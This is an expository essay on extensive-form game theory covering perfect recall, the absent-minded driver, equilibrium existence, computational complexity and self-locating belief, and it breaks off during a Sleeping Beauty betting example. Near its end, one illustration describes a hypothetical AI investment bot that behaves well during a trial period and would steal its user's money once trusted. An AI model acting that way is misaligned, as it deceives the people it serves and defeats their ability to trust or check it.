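# The absent-minded driver, perfect recall, and games that players with clocks cannot play

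## Game trees and what it takes to play one

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree of moves, some made by players and some by chance. Every branch ends in payoffs, and the tree records what each player knows whenever her turn comes. Game theorists use such trees to model card games, auctions and negotiations. Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2018) proved in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* that people cannot play some games that can be drawn this way, including some in which no player has to forget anything.

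Forgetting causes the more familiar problem. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver who, on reaching the second of two highway exits that look alike, cannot remember passing the first. A driver with an ordinary memory cannot play that game, because he would know which exit he had reached. Theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming perfect recall, which means roughly that players remember everything they have known and done. But in some games with perfect recall, players who can tell the time will learn something from it that they should not know, however the organiser schedules the moves. Players with no sense of time could play these games as drawn.

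### A card game as a tree

Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker named after the mathematician Harold Kuhn, is small enough to describe in full. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) uses it as a running example. The deck consists of a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players pays a compulsory stake of $1, the ante, and receives one card, which the other does not see. Player 1 then either checks, which adds no money, or bets a further $1.

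If she bets, Player 2 can fold and lose his ante, or call by matching the bet. If she checks, Player 2 can also check, or he can bet $1, and then Player 1 must fold or call. The player with the higher card wins $1 if both check, and $2 if one bets and the other calls.

The tree for this game starts with a single point, or node, at the top. This node belongs to chance, a fictitious player who acts with fixed probabilities. Six branches leave it, one for each way of dealing each player one of the three cards, and each has probability 1/6. On the branch JK, for example, Player 1 gets the Jack and Player 2 gets the King.

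Every branch leads to the same small piece of tree, which has four decision nodes, where a player must choose: Player 1's opening move, Player 2's reply to a check, Player 2's reply to a bet, and Player 1's answer if she has checked and he has bet. Each piece has five endings, so the whole tree has 24 decision nodes below the chance node and 30 endings. Each ending shows the payoffs in dollars. A path is a route down the tree from the top, and a complete path is one hand of the game. In the hand "JK, check, bet, fold", Player 1 loses $1 and Player 2 wins it.

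Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe the tree as an omniscient observer's view of the game, which no player has. Player 1, holding the Queen, cannot tell whether she is at the node after the deal QJ or the one after QK. To record this, game theorists put the two nodes into one information set, a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player, and each contains two nodes because there are always two cards that the opponent might hold. All the nodes in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could use her options to tell them apart.

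The information sets depend on the rules about who sees what, and they can change while the moves stay the same. Farina gives three variations:

- The dealer tells Player 1 what Player 2 holds. Her six information sets then break up into twelve, with one node in each.
- Player 2 may not look at his own card. He has only two information sets left, one for after a check and one for after a bet, with six nodes in each.
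- Player 1 may look at her card only if she checks. All six of her opening nodes then fall into a single set.

An information set limits what a player can observe, but she can still reason about where she is, as Piccione and Rubinstein stress in explaining how to read the model. Suppose Player 1 holds the Queen. At first she should think her opponent equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. She then checks and he bets, and she knows that he bets after a check only when he has the King. Her new information set also has two nodes, but she can now be sure which one she has reached. The rules of the game allow this kind of inference.

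A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node, so players always know everything that has happened so far. Perfect recall requires only that each player remember what she has learned and done. Kuhn poker has perfect recall but not perfect information.

### Strategies and expected payoffs

A pure strategy is a rule that fixes one action for each of a player's information sets. Bohnenblust, in an introduction to game theory for general readers, described it as a set of instructions complete enough for a deputy to play in one's place. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has six information sets with two actions at each, so she has 2^6 = 64 pure strategies. Some of a strategy's instructions may never be used, because the strategy itself keeps the player from reaching the situations they cover. For example, a strategy that bets with the King must still specify what she would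 do with the King if she had checked and Player 2 had bet.

Once both players have chosen a page, only chance is left to decide the outcome. The value of the pair of pages to a player is her expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible payoff times its probability. Bohnenblust's example is a die roll that pays $2 for a one or a two and $5 for anything else. Its expected payoff is 2 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = $4.

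For the same calculation in Kuhn poker, we assume that Player 2 bets after a check only with the King, and calls a bet only with the King. Player 1 compares two strategies. In the cautious strategy, she bets with the King, checks with the Queen or the Jack, and folds if Player 2 then bets. The bluffing strategy is the same except that she also bets with the Jack.

| Deal (Player 1, Player 2) | Cautious page | Payoff to Player 1 | Bluffing page | Payoff to Player 1 |
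|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Queen | check, check | −1 | bet, fold | +1 |
| Jack, King | check, bet, fold | −1 | bet, call | −2 |
| Queen, Jack | check, check | +1 | check, check | +1 |
| Queen, King | check, bet, fold | −1 | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| King, Jack | bet, fold | +1 | bet, fold | +1 |
| King, Queen | bet, fold | +1 | bet, fold | +1 |

The cautious payoffs add up to 0 and the bluffing payoffs to +1. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the expected payoff is 0 for caution and 1/6 of a dollar, about 17 cents a hand, for bluffing. The bluff works because this opponent folds the Queen too easily. If he learned that she always bet with the Jack, he could start calling with the Queen, so she has a reason to be less predictable.

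She can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, she draws one pure strategy at random before play. She might roll a die before the deal and use the bluffing page on a one or a two, and the cautious page otherwise. Her expected payoff is 1/3 × 1/6 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/18. Bohnenblust pointed out that a player can safely announce the best mixed strategy in a game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss. She cannot reveal which page she will use, because she does not know it herself.

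A behavioural strategy is a rule that makes a new random choice each time the player reaches an information set. Using one, Player 1 looks at her card before rolling a die, and if it is the Jack, she rolls and bets with probability 1/3. Her average payoff with the Jack is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 against the Queen and 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × (−1) = −4/3 against the King. Her payoffs from the other four deals sum to +2, so the total is 1/3. Dividing by the six deals gives an average of 1/18, as before.

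The two methods agree here, but mixed and behavioural strategies are generally different objects. A mixed strategy for Player 1 is a list of 64 probabilities, one for each page, and can make her choice at one information set depend on her choice at another, whereas a behavioural strategy is six separate probabilities. Jakobsen and colleagues note that perfect recall is needed to guarantee that behavioural strategies can do everything mixed ones can. The words "each time" in the definition also make no difference in Kuhn poker, because no information set comes up twice in one hand. The absent-minded driver can reach the same information set twice, so much of the argument about him depends on those two words.

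### What playing the tree demands

Bohnenblust used his book of strategies to simplify games. Each player privately gives an umpire a page number, and the umpire deals the cards and follows the two sets of instructions. The players need not be in the room. If this counted as playing the game, every tree would be playable. The absent-minded driver could send an umpire the instruction "never exit", and his memory would not matter. Jakobsen and colleagues reject this shortcut because having players declare whole strategies at once "violates the natural interpretation of the extensive form" and would let people play games of forgetting just as well.

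From here on, implementing a game means having real players make the moves in the order of the tree, each knowing exactly what her information sets contain and no more. In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2022) imagine a mediator, perhaps software running an auction or a laboratory experiment, that sends each player messages as the game goes on. Each message gives the player some information about the play so far, possibly very little, and lists the actions now open to her.

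In Kuhn poker the referee deals, then tells Player 1 that she has the Queen and asks her to check or bet. He then tells Player 2 that he has the King and that his opponent checked, and asks him to check or bet. If Player 2 bets, the referee tells Player 1 and asks her to fold or call. The referee must call the players in the order of the tree, tell each of them only which information set they are in, and reveal nothing else. The last requirement is the hardest, because almost anything can reveal information, including a scratched card, a change in the referee's voice or a polite message. Battigalli and Generoso contrast a last player who hears nothing until her turn with one who gets a note after every move by somebody else, asking her to wait. The second player can count the notes, which would spoil a game where she should not know how many moves came before hers.

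Kuhn poker passes the test. At her second decision, Player 1 remembers her card and that she checked, but her information set already includes both facts, so her memory adds nothing. A watch doesn't help her either, because her opening move is always the first after the deal, Player 2's is always the second, and her answer to a bet is always the third. The two nodes in any information set are therefore equally deep in the tree, and the referee can call one move a minute without revealing which node has been reached. According to Jakobsen and colleagues, the same schedule works for many games, including Texas Hold'em, where every action is public.

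A small change to the tree of Kuhn poker makes memory a problem. A theorist can keep all the moves but merge the three information sets at which Player 1 answers a bet into one, so that on her second turn she no longer knows which card she holds. But a real player has already looked at her card. Even if the referee takes it back and refuses to say what it was, she remembers it and so knows more than the tree allows.

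Battigalli and Generoso trace the difficulty to the way the standard model records information. An information set combines what the rules disclose to a player with what she remembers, and a referee controls only the first. They quote Kuhn's 1953 explanation of perfect recall, that each player is "allowed by the rules of the game to remember" what he knew and chose before, and object that it is unclear how any rules could prevent him. They propose to describe the rules as a flow of messages and to describe the players' memories separately. Their diagnosis seems right. If a tree contains forgetting, the players themselves have to forget, and a referee cannot make ordinary people do that. The driver's case is more extreme than that of the forgotten card, since he must lose track of having moved at all. Piccione and Rubinstein also deny him any external device for keeping track, which rules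 out a note on the dashboard.

An implementation can also fail because the player can tell the time, even if she remembers nothing about the moves that she shouldn't. Battigalli and Generoso reasonably assume that every player hears when the game begins, so a player with a watch can see how long the referee took to reach her. If her information set contains one node near the top of the tree and another further down, the delay may show her which one she is at. The referee can sometimes prevent this by waiting, so that he reaches her at the same time in either case, but Jakobsen and colleagues proved that in some games no schedule can hide this information. In their simplest example, a coin toss decides which of two players the referee asks first, and neither player should know whether she is first or second. Both have perfect recall, so the game does not require either to forget anything,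 but the time at which they are asked can reveal the order.

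## Perfect recall, forgetting and absent-mindedness

Perfect recall has so far meant, roughly, that players remember everything they have known and done. The exact definition uses a player's experience at a node, which is the ordered list of the information sets she has met on the way there and the actions she took at them, ending with the set she is in now. A game has perfect recall if, for every player, her experience is the same at every node in any one of her information sets.

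Kuhn poker meets this condition. When Player 1 holds the Queen and must answer a bet, for example, her experience is the same whichever card Player 2 holds, because she never learned which card it was. The condition fails only when a player reaches an information set where she no longer knows something she once knew.

### Three ways to lose track

Piccione and Rubinstein use small one-player examples to separate three kinds of failure. In one, the player forgets what she was told. Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives a version with payoffs, retold here with a coin. The player can stop at once and receive 3, or go on and watch a fair coin land. She can then leave with 2, or continue to a last decision, where she must name the side that came up. A correct answer earns 5 for heads and 6 for tails, and a wrong answer earns nothing. By the time she answers, she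 has forgotten how the coin landed. Her last information set therefore contains two nodes with different experiences, because she saw heads before reaching one and tails before reaching the other.

A player can also forget what she did. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-player game in which she chooses left or right, and later chooses again without remembering her first choice. She gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice, and nothing for a mismatch. The game involves no chance, so she can forget only her own action.

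The absent-minded driver does not know whether he has already moved. At the first intersection, his experience is the single information set "at an intersection". At the second, it is the sequence "at an intersection, continue, at an intersection". Both nodes belong to the same information set and lie on the same path, which defines absent-mindedness.

Perfect recall rules out absent-mindedness. If a path meets one information set at two nodes, the experience at the later node consists of the experience at the earlier one plus at least one action and one more information set. The later experience is therefore longer, but perfect recall requires the two to be equal.

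A game can lack perfect recall without involving absent-mindedness. In the coin game and the left-right game, which both lack perfect recall, no path passes through the same information set twice.

### Drawing a plan or randomising on the way

Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using behavioural strategies. For every mixed strategy the player has, there is a behavioural strategy that leads to each ending with the same probability, whatever the other players do, and every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy in the same sense.

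Kuhn poker shows how to convert a mixed strategy into a behavioural one. Before the deal, Player 1 draws one of three plans for the Jack, each with probability 1/3: bet; check, then fold; or check, then call. In the matching behavioural strategy, she bets with probability 1/3 at her opening move. If she checks and then faces a bet, she calls with probability 1/2, because the two checking plans were equally likely. She therefore checks and would call a bet with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as in the mixed strategy.

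The conversion works because each information set has a single experience, which determines which plans the player could still be following. It fails in the left-right game. Suppose she draws "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability. To reproduce this, she would have to go right at her second decision with probability 0 after going left and probability 1 after going right, but a behavioural strategy allows only one probability for both nodes. If she tosses a fair coin at each decision, her two choices will differ half the time.

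*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kuhn also showed the equivalence needs perfect recall. If players forget but are not absent-minded, mixed strategies can achieve everything that behavioural ones can, and sometimes more. With absent-mindedness, behavioural strategies can also achieve outcomes that mixed ones cannot. The driver gets home only if he continues at the first intersection and exits at the second, but a pure strategy makes him do the same thing at both. A mixed strategy picks one of these pure strategies in advance, so it never gets him home, while randomising at each intersection sometimes does.

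A player who is alone and not absent-minded does not need to randomise. Each path passes through an information set at most once, so her expected payoff is linear in the probabilities she uses there. She can therefore shift all the probability to the best action without lowering her payoff, and repeat this at every other set until she has a pure strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to John Isbell, who published it in 1957.

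### Plans that stop looking optimal

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if, at each information set it reaches, no other strategy for the rest of the game has a higher expected payoff. In games with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal at the start if and only if it is time consistent.

The coin game has no such guarantee. The best plan is to watch the coin, leave with 2 if it lands heads, and go on and answer "tails" for 6 if it lands tails. This plan is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4. But once the player has seen heads, she would rather go on and answer "heads" for 5. Her preferences have not changed, and she always knew she might see heads.

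Battigalli finds it hard to make sense of this temptation. At the last decision the player will have no sign that she has left her plan, so she will assume that she is following it. She will conclude that the coin showed tails and give the wrong answer. He proposes a weaker test, in which she may change her action at one information set but must expect to follow the plan at every later set that the plan can reach. Every optimal plan passes this test.

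His objection seems right for a player who cannot leave herself a message, but some plans that are not optimal also pass the weaker test. One is to go on after heads, leave after tails, and always answer "heads". This plan is worth only (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, but no single change improves it. With perfect recall, the same plans pass both tests, and all of them are optimal.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a forgetful player's optimal and time-consistent strategies still coincide if she is not absent-minded and, roughly, never forgets what she knew about chance. In the left-right game, for example, "right, right" remains the best plan throughout. But if she starts from "left, left", which yields 1, she can't reach the best plan by improving one choice at a time, because changing either choice alone reduces her payoff to zero.

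### Solving a game with linear equations

Perfect recall also makes games easier to solve with a computer. Solving a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also gives a player the best payoff she can guarantee.

A mixed strategy for Player 1 in Kuhn poker already needs 64 probabilities, and in larger games the list soon becomes too long to write down. The sequence form is much shorter. It records, for each sequence of actions that a player could take, the probability that her strategy plays every action in it. With each card, Player 1 has four such sequences: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. For the Jack in the example above, the four numbers are 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The three cards therefore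 need twelve numbers, plus a fixed 1 for the sequence with no actions.

These numbers must satisfy two equations for each card. The probabilities of betting and checking add up to 1, and the probabilities of the two sequences that begin with a check add up to the probability of checking. The probability of any ending is the probability of the deal times one number from each player, so if the opponent's strategy is fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in her own numbers. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising linear quantities under linear constraints, can then find an equilibrium. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree.

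Without perfect recall, a player's expected payoff includes products of the player's own choice probabilities. In the left-right game, a player who goes right with probability a at the first decision and b at the second has an expected payoff of 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is not linear in a and b together. With absent-mindedness, the expected payoff also includes powers of a single probability. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a road with three identical intersections, where leaving at the third pays 10 and never leaving pays 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each intersection has an expected payoff of p³ + 10p²(1 − p).

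Any polynomial can arise in this way. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) established a one-to-one correspondence between such games and polynomials in several variables. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of a polynomial, which may have many lower peaks where a search can get stuck.

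### Games without an equilibrium

Every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. In 2008, Philipp Wichardt published a game with imperfect recall that has none, and Tewolde and colleagues retell it as a penalty shoot-out. The striker picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices agree. The goalkeeper picks a side without seeing either choice.

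In an equilibrium, neither the striker nor the goalkeeper could favour one side, because the other would exploit it, so both would have to choose left and right with equal probability. But against such a goalkeeper, the striker does better by always choosing left, because her two choices then always match. With the 2024 paper's payoffs, this raises her average payoff from 0 to 1. The goalkeeper would then always dive left, and the striker would want to switch. An equilibrium does exist in mixed strategies, where the striker randomly picks "left, left" or "right, right" before play. Tewolde and colleagues set it aside because coordinating the two choices "would imply a form of memory".

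Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, construct a similar case by adding a policeman to the driver's road. The policeman waits either at the first exit or further along the highway, and a camera ensures that the driver is caught if he takes the second exit. If the driver escapes, he receives 1 and the policeman loses 1. Otherwise, the driver receives 0.

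Let q be the probability that the policeman waits at the first exit. The driver escapes if he passes both exits while the policeman is at the first, or takes the first exit while the policeman is further on. His expected payoff is p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is convex in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, and the driver will either always exit or always continue. The policeman's best reply is to wait where the driver will go, but the driver then wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium.

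Lambert and colleagues recover an equilibrium, which they call a multiselves equilibrium, by restricting what a player may reconsider. At an intersection, the driver may change only the action he is about to take, and he assumes that he will follow his old rule if he comes to another intersection. They prove that every finite game has a multiselves equilibrium.

In the policeman's game we can find it from two conditions. The policeman must be indifferent between his two positions, which requires p² = 1 − p and gives p ≈ 0.62. The driver must be indifferent between continuing and exiting. He reaches the second intersection p times on average for each time he reaches the first, so he gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of p. Continuing leads to escape with probability pq from the first and q from the second, while exiting works only at the first, with probability 1 − q. With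 these weights, the two options balance when 2pq = 1 − q, so q ≈ 0.45.

With these numbers the driver escapes about 38% of the time, but if he always exited against the same policeman, he would escape about 55% of the time. The solution counts as an equilibrium only because he is not allowed to change both decisions together. Lambert and colleagues accept that their concept is reasonable only to those who share this view of what a player controls.

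### How hard the search becomes

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of these problems with complexity classes. NP contains the yes-or-no questions where a correct "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. The hardest of these are NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. ∃ℝ covers questions about whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities, and ∃∀ℝ covers questions about whether some numbers do so whatever values a second group of numbers takes. Σ₂ᵖ covers questions such as whether some strategy works against every reply, when the options are finite. Δ₂ᵖ contains the questions a computer could settle quickly if it could get instant answers to NP questions. CLS, PLS and PPAD contain search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find.

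Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that even in games with just one player, it is NP-hard to decide whether she can reach a given expected payoff. This holds without absent-mindedness, in trees only four moves deep with two actions at each information set. The problem remains NP-complete even when the permitted error is a small fixed fraction of the payoff range.

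| Problem | With perfect recall | With imperfect recall | Source for imperfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one player reach a given payoff, exactly? | Polynomial time | ∃ℝ-complete | Gimbert and colleagues |
| Does a behavioural Nash equilibrium exist, exactly? | Always | ∃ℝ-hard, and in ∃∀ℝ | Tewolde and colleagues |
| The same, with a small error allowed | Always | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Tewolde and colleagues |
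| What can a player guarantee with mixed strategies in a two-player zero-sum game? | Polynomial time | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Carminati and colleagues |
| The same, with behavioural strategies | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Carminati and colleagues |
| Find an approximate multiselves equilibrium for one player | Polynomial time | CLS-complete | Tewolde and colleagues |
| The same, for several players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | Tewolde and colleagues |

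Carminati and colleagues study two problems in games where players always know how many moves have been made, which rules out absent-mindedness. Both problems are NP-complete if only one of the two sides forgets.

The last two rows follow Lambert and colleagues in letting the driver change only one action on one occasion. If he assumes that any change will apply every time he reaches the information set, the search becomes harder. For one player with a fixed number of actions at each set, it is PLS-complete. With several players, an equilibrium of this kind may not exist, and deciding whether one does is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when a small error is allowed.

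Some computations are easier when players forget only their own past actions. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) studied such games in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*. A player can find her best reply to an opponent whose strategy she knows in polynomial time, but finding the strategy that guarantees her the highest payoff is still NP-hard.

In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues tested how well algorithms do in practice on 61 one-player problems. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the true optimum, failed on all but tiny instances. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds, was often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, with payoffs at least as high. But it searches only for plans that no small adjustment improves, so it may miss the best one.

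In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) approach the best value from above by solving a series of easier problems. For almost all games, the series reaches the exact value after finitely many problems. For one player without absent-mindedness, it always does, and the number of information sets determines how many problems are enough. The problems grow quickly in size, so this does not contradict the hardness results.

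Carminati and colleagues convert a game with forgetting into a larger one with perfect recall. They tested this on card games in which two allied players, who cannot see each other's cards, are treated as one forgetful player. For a poker game with about 1.3 million nodes, their program took 18 seconds to set up and 25 seconds to solve the game to high accuracy, while an earlier method needed more than six hours. But the program ran out of memory on a version of Kuhn poker with only 33,001 nodes, where the earlier method finished in under two seconds. The players in the smaller game had far more to forget, which affected the program more than the size of the tree did.

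### Is perfect recall part of being rational?

Reinhard Selten, whose 1975 article helped make perfect recall a standard assumption, treated it as a requirement of rationality. He wrote that game theory studies "absolutely rational decision makers whose capabilities of reasoning and memorizing are unlimited", and that games whose players are individuals must therefore have perfect recall. He made an exception for teams, and Battigalli notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already modelled a pair of bridge partners as one forgetful player.

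The other view is that memory is part of the situation, like the cards a player holds. Lambert and colleagues note that a player with imperfect recall can understand the whole game tree and follow a strategy of any complexity. She lacks only some facts about the past, and she can plan for that. Tewolde and colleagues add that designers sometimes have good reasons to build forgetful agents, such as an AI driving assistant that must judge a human driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about that person.

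Selten's argument combines memory and reasoning, which are separate abilities. A person may reason perfectly with a poor memory, and the definition of perfect recall does not refer to how well she reasons. The second view therefore seems better, though Piccione and Rubinstein add a qualification. A driver might picture every intersection he has passed and still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. The tree would look the same as if he had forgotten, but his problem would be faulty reasoning.

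If memory is part of the situation, we can measure how much a player would gain from perfect recall. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* by splitting each information set just enough to separate nodes that the player reaches through different experiences, then comparing payoffs. With perfect recall, the player in the coin game would always go on and answer correctly, so her expected payoff would rise from 4 to 5.5. In the left-right game it would stay at 2, because she can already plan to go right twice. Berker and colleagues proved that a lone player who plans optimally loses from forgetting only if the game involves absent-mindedness or chance.

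A lone player can always ignore what she remembers, so a better memory cannot reduce the payoff of her best plan, but in games with other players, better memory can leave everyone worse off. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is considering an investment bot called Bobble that comes with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a little compensation. If it cooperates, it gains control of her money and can invest it for her or steal it.

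Suppose that Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over. Cheating would probably expose it before it had any money to take, so it cooperates throughout, and Alice can trust it. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well in the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice would foresee this and walk away, and both would end up with less.

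## The driver's best plan and his beliefs on the road

The absent-minded driver has no opponent, and chance makes no moves in his game, so his memory is the only source of difficulty. In Piccione and Rubinstein's story, he is in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. To get home, he must take the highway and turn off at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot go back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. He knows before he leaves that he will not be able to tell the two exits apart.

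### Planning at the bar

At the planning stage, before he sets out, the driver has only two pure strategies, because he has only one information set. If he always exits, he turns off at the first intersection and gets 0. If he never exits, he reaches the motel and gets 1. His best pure strategy is therefore never to exit, although a driver with an ordinary memory would get 4.

Choosing a pure strategy at random in the bar (a mixed strategy) does not help the driver, because his expected payoff is then a weighted average of 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1.

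He does better if he tosses a fair coin at each intersection. He then takes the first exit with probability 1/2, gets home with probability 1/4 and reaches the motel with probability 1/4. His expected payoff is 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25.

A biased coin is better still. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He gets home if he continues and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

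V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

This plan gets him home with probability 2/9, which is less than the 1/4 he would get by tossing a fair coin. But the coin would send him into the disastrous area half the time, while the best plan does so only a third of the time.

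How much the driver should randomise depends on the value of the motel. If it is worth m instead of 1, his expected payoff is 4p − (4 − m)p², and the best p is 2/(4 − m) when m is less than 2. If the motel is worth nothing, he should toss a fair coin. If it is worth 2 or more, he should never exit, so randomising doesn't help him even though his memory is just as bad.

These calculations assume that he has a suitable coin and that he forgets each toss. If he remembered tossing it, he would know that he had already passed an intersection. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object to assuming the coin, because they see no reason why a definition of rational behaviour should require that people can randomise. A driver who cannot randomise can do no better than continue to the motel, for a payoff of 1.

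### Who gains from randomising

John Isbell showed that a lone player who is not absent-minded never needs to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that for every tree with absent-mindedness, there are payoffs that make randomising strictly better than every pure strategy.

Isbell's result depends on each path crossing an information set at most once, which keeps the expected payoff linear. The driver crosses his information set twice on the way to the motel, so he gets there with probability p², and his expected payoff is no longer a weighted average of the payoffs from always exiting and always continuing. Those payoffs are 0 and 1, but continuing with probability p = 2/3 gives him an expected payoff of 4/3.

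To prove the converse, take any tree with absent-mindedness, where some path meets the same information set twice. Let the player take a different action at the later node from the one she took at the earlier node, then follow the tree to some ending. Give that ending a payoff of 1 and every other ending a payoff of 0. A pure strategy prescribes the same action at both nodes, so it never reaches that ending. A behavioural strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes does, so its expected payoff is positive. In the driver's tree, these payoffs are 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise.

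The same need to randomise can arise without any loss of memory, if many copies of one decision maker cannot communicate. Tewolde and colleagues describe a company whose content recommendation system runs separately on many people's phones. The company wants to find out what users like, but the phones report back only after a day. With a pure strategy, every phone would show the same content and the company would learn very little. It learns more if each phone selects content at random.

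### Two rules for beliefs at an intersection

At the action stage, the driver has reached an intersection and wonders which one it is. In a game without absent-mindedness, a player can answer such a question with Bayes' rule, dividing the probability of reaching a node by the probability of reaching its information set. The results add up to 1 because no play of the game reaches more than one node in the set. But every trip that reaches the driver's second intersection has already passed through the first. At p = 2/3, the probabilities of reaching the two intersections are 1 and 2/3, which add up to 5/3.

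Piccione and Rubinstein suggest dividing by this total anyway. The probability of being at the first intersection is then

1/(1 + p),

and the probability of being at the second is p/(1 + p). They call these beliefs "consistent", and the method can be called the frequency rule, because it matches what would happen over many trips. If the driver makes 300 trips with p = 2/3, he arrives at the first intersection 300 times and at the second about 200 times. Of his 500 arrivals, 3/5 are at the first intersection.

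They also find a different rule reasonable. It starts from complete trips. Each path keeps the probability it had at the bar, and the driver divides that probability equally among the intersections on the path. A trip that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − p and contains one intersection, so its whole probability goes to the first intersection. All other trips contain two intersections and have total probability p, so half of this goes to each. The first intersection therefore gets

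(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

Piccione and Rubinstein call these beliefs "Z-consistent", after the letter they use for the set of endings. A more descriptive name is the path-splitting rule.

| Probability of continuing, p | First intersection, frequency rule | First intersection, path-splitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rules agree when the driver always exits or never does. More generally, Halpern (2004) proved in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* that they give the same beliefs exactly when all the paths that might occur cross the information set equally often. Otherwise, the frequency rule gives more weight to the paths that cross the set more often.

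Halpern also shows that the disagreement disappears if the player always knows the time, because she can then tell apart any two points on the same path, and no path crosses an information set more than once. The same two answers are possible in a variant he describes, where a person forgets nothing but does not notice time passing. He concludes that the difficulty comes more from not knowing the time than from forgetting. For the driver the two go together, since with a watch and a rough idea of his speed he could work out which intersection he had reached.

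### Betting on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which rule is right, but they use bets to argue against path splitting. In their example, the trip is slightly different. A fair coin sends the driver down either a short road with one intersection or a long road with two. All three intersections look alike, and he never exits. The frequency rule gives each intersection probability 1/3. The path-splitting rule gives 1/2 to the intersection on the short road and 1/4 to each of the two on the long road.

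At every intersection, the driver is offered a bet that wins him $1.10 if he is on the short road and loses him $1 if he is on the long one. With path-splitting beliefs, he expects to gain 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = $0.05, so he accepts. But on the long road he accepts at both intersections and loses $2, so his expected result for the whole trip is 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 2 = −$0.45. With frequency beliefs, his expected result on each bet would be 1/3 × 1.10 − 2/3 × 1 = −$0.30, and he would decline.

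The argument assumes that he meets the bet at every intersection, that the losses accumulate, and that he judges each bet on its own. Suppose instead that he keeps his path-splitting beliefs but reasons that if he accepts here, he will accept wherever the same bet comes up. He then expects 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 2 = −$0.45, the correct figure for the trip, and declines. A driver with frequency beliefs must not reason this way, because his beliefs already give the long road extra weight for its second intersection, so he would count the second loss twice.

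Philosophers debate a similar choice between the two rules in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, traces partly to Piccione and Rubinstein's example. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and give her a drug that makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, the value the path-splitting rule gives, because she always knew she would wake and so has learned nothing new about the coin. "Thirders", including Elga, say 1/3, the value the frequency rule gives, because over many repetitions about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

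Halpern uses Sleeping Beauty to show that bets can exploit either side. The first pair of bets, which he takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, works against a halfer. Before the experiment, she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it landed heads. She considers both prices fair.

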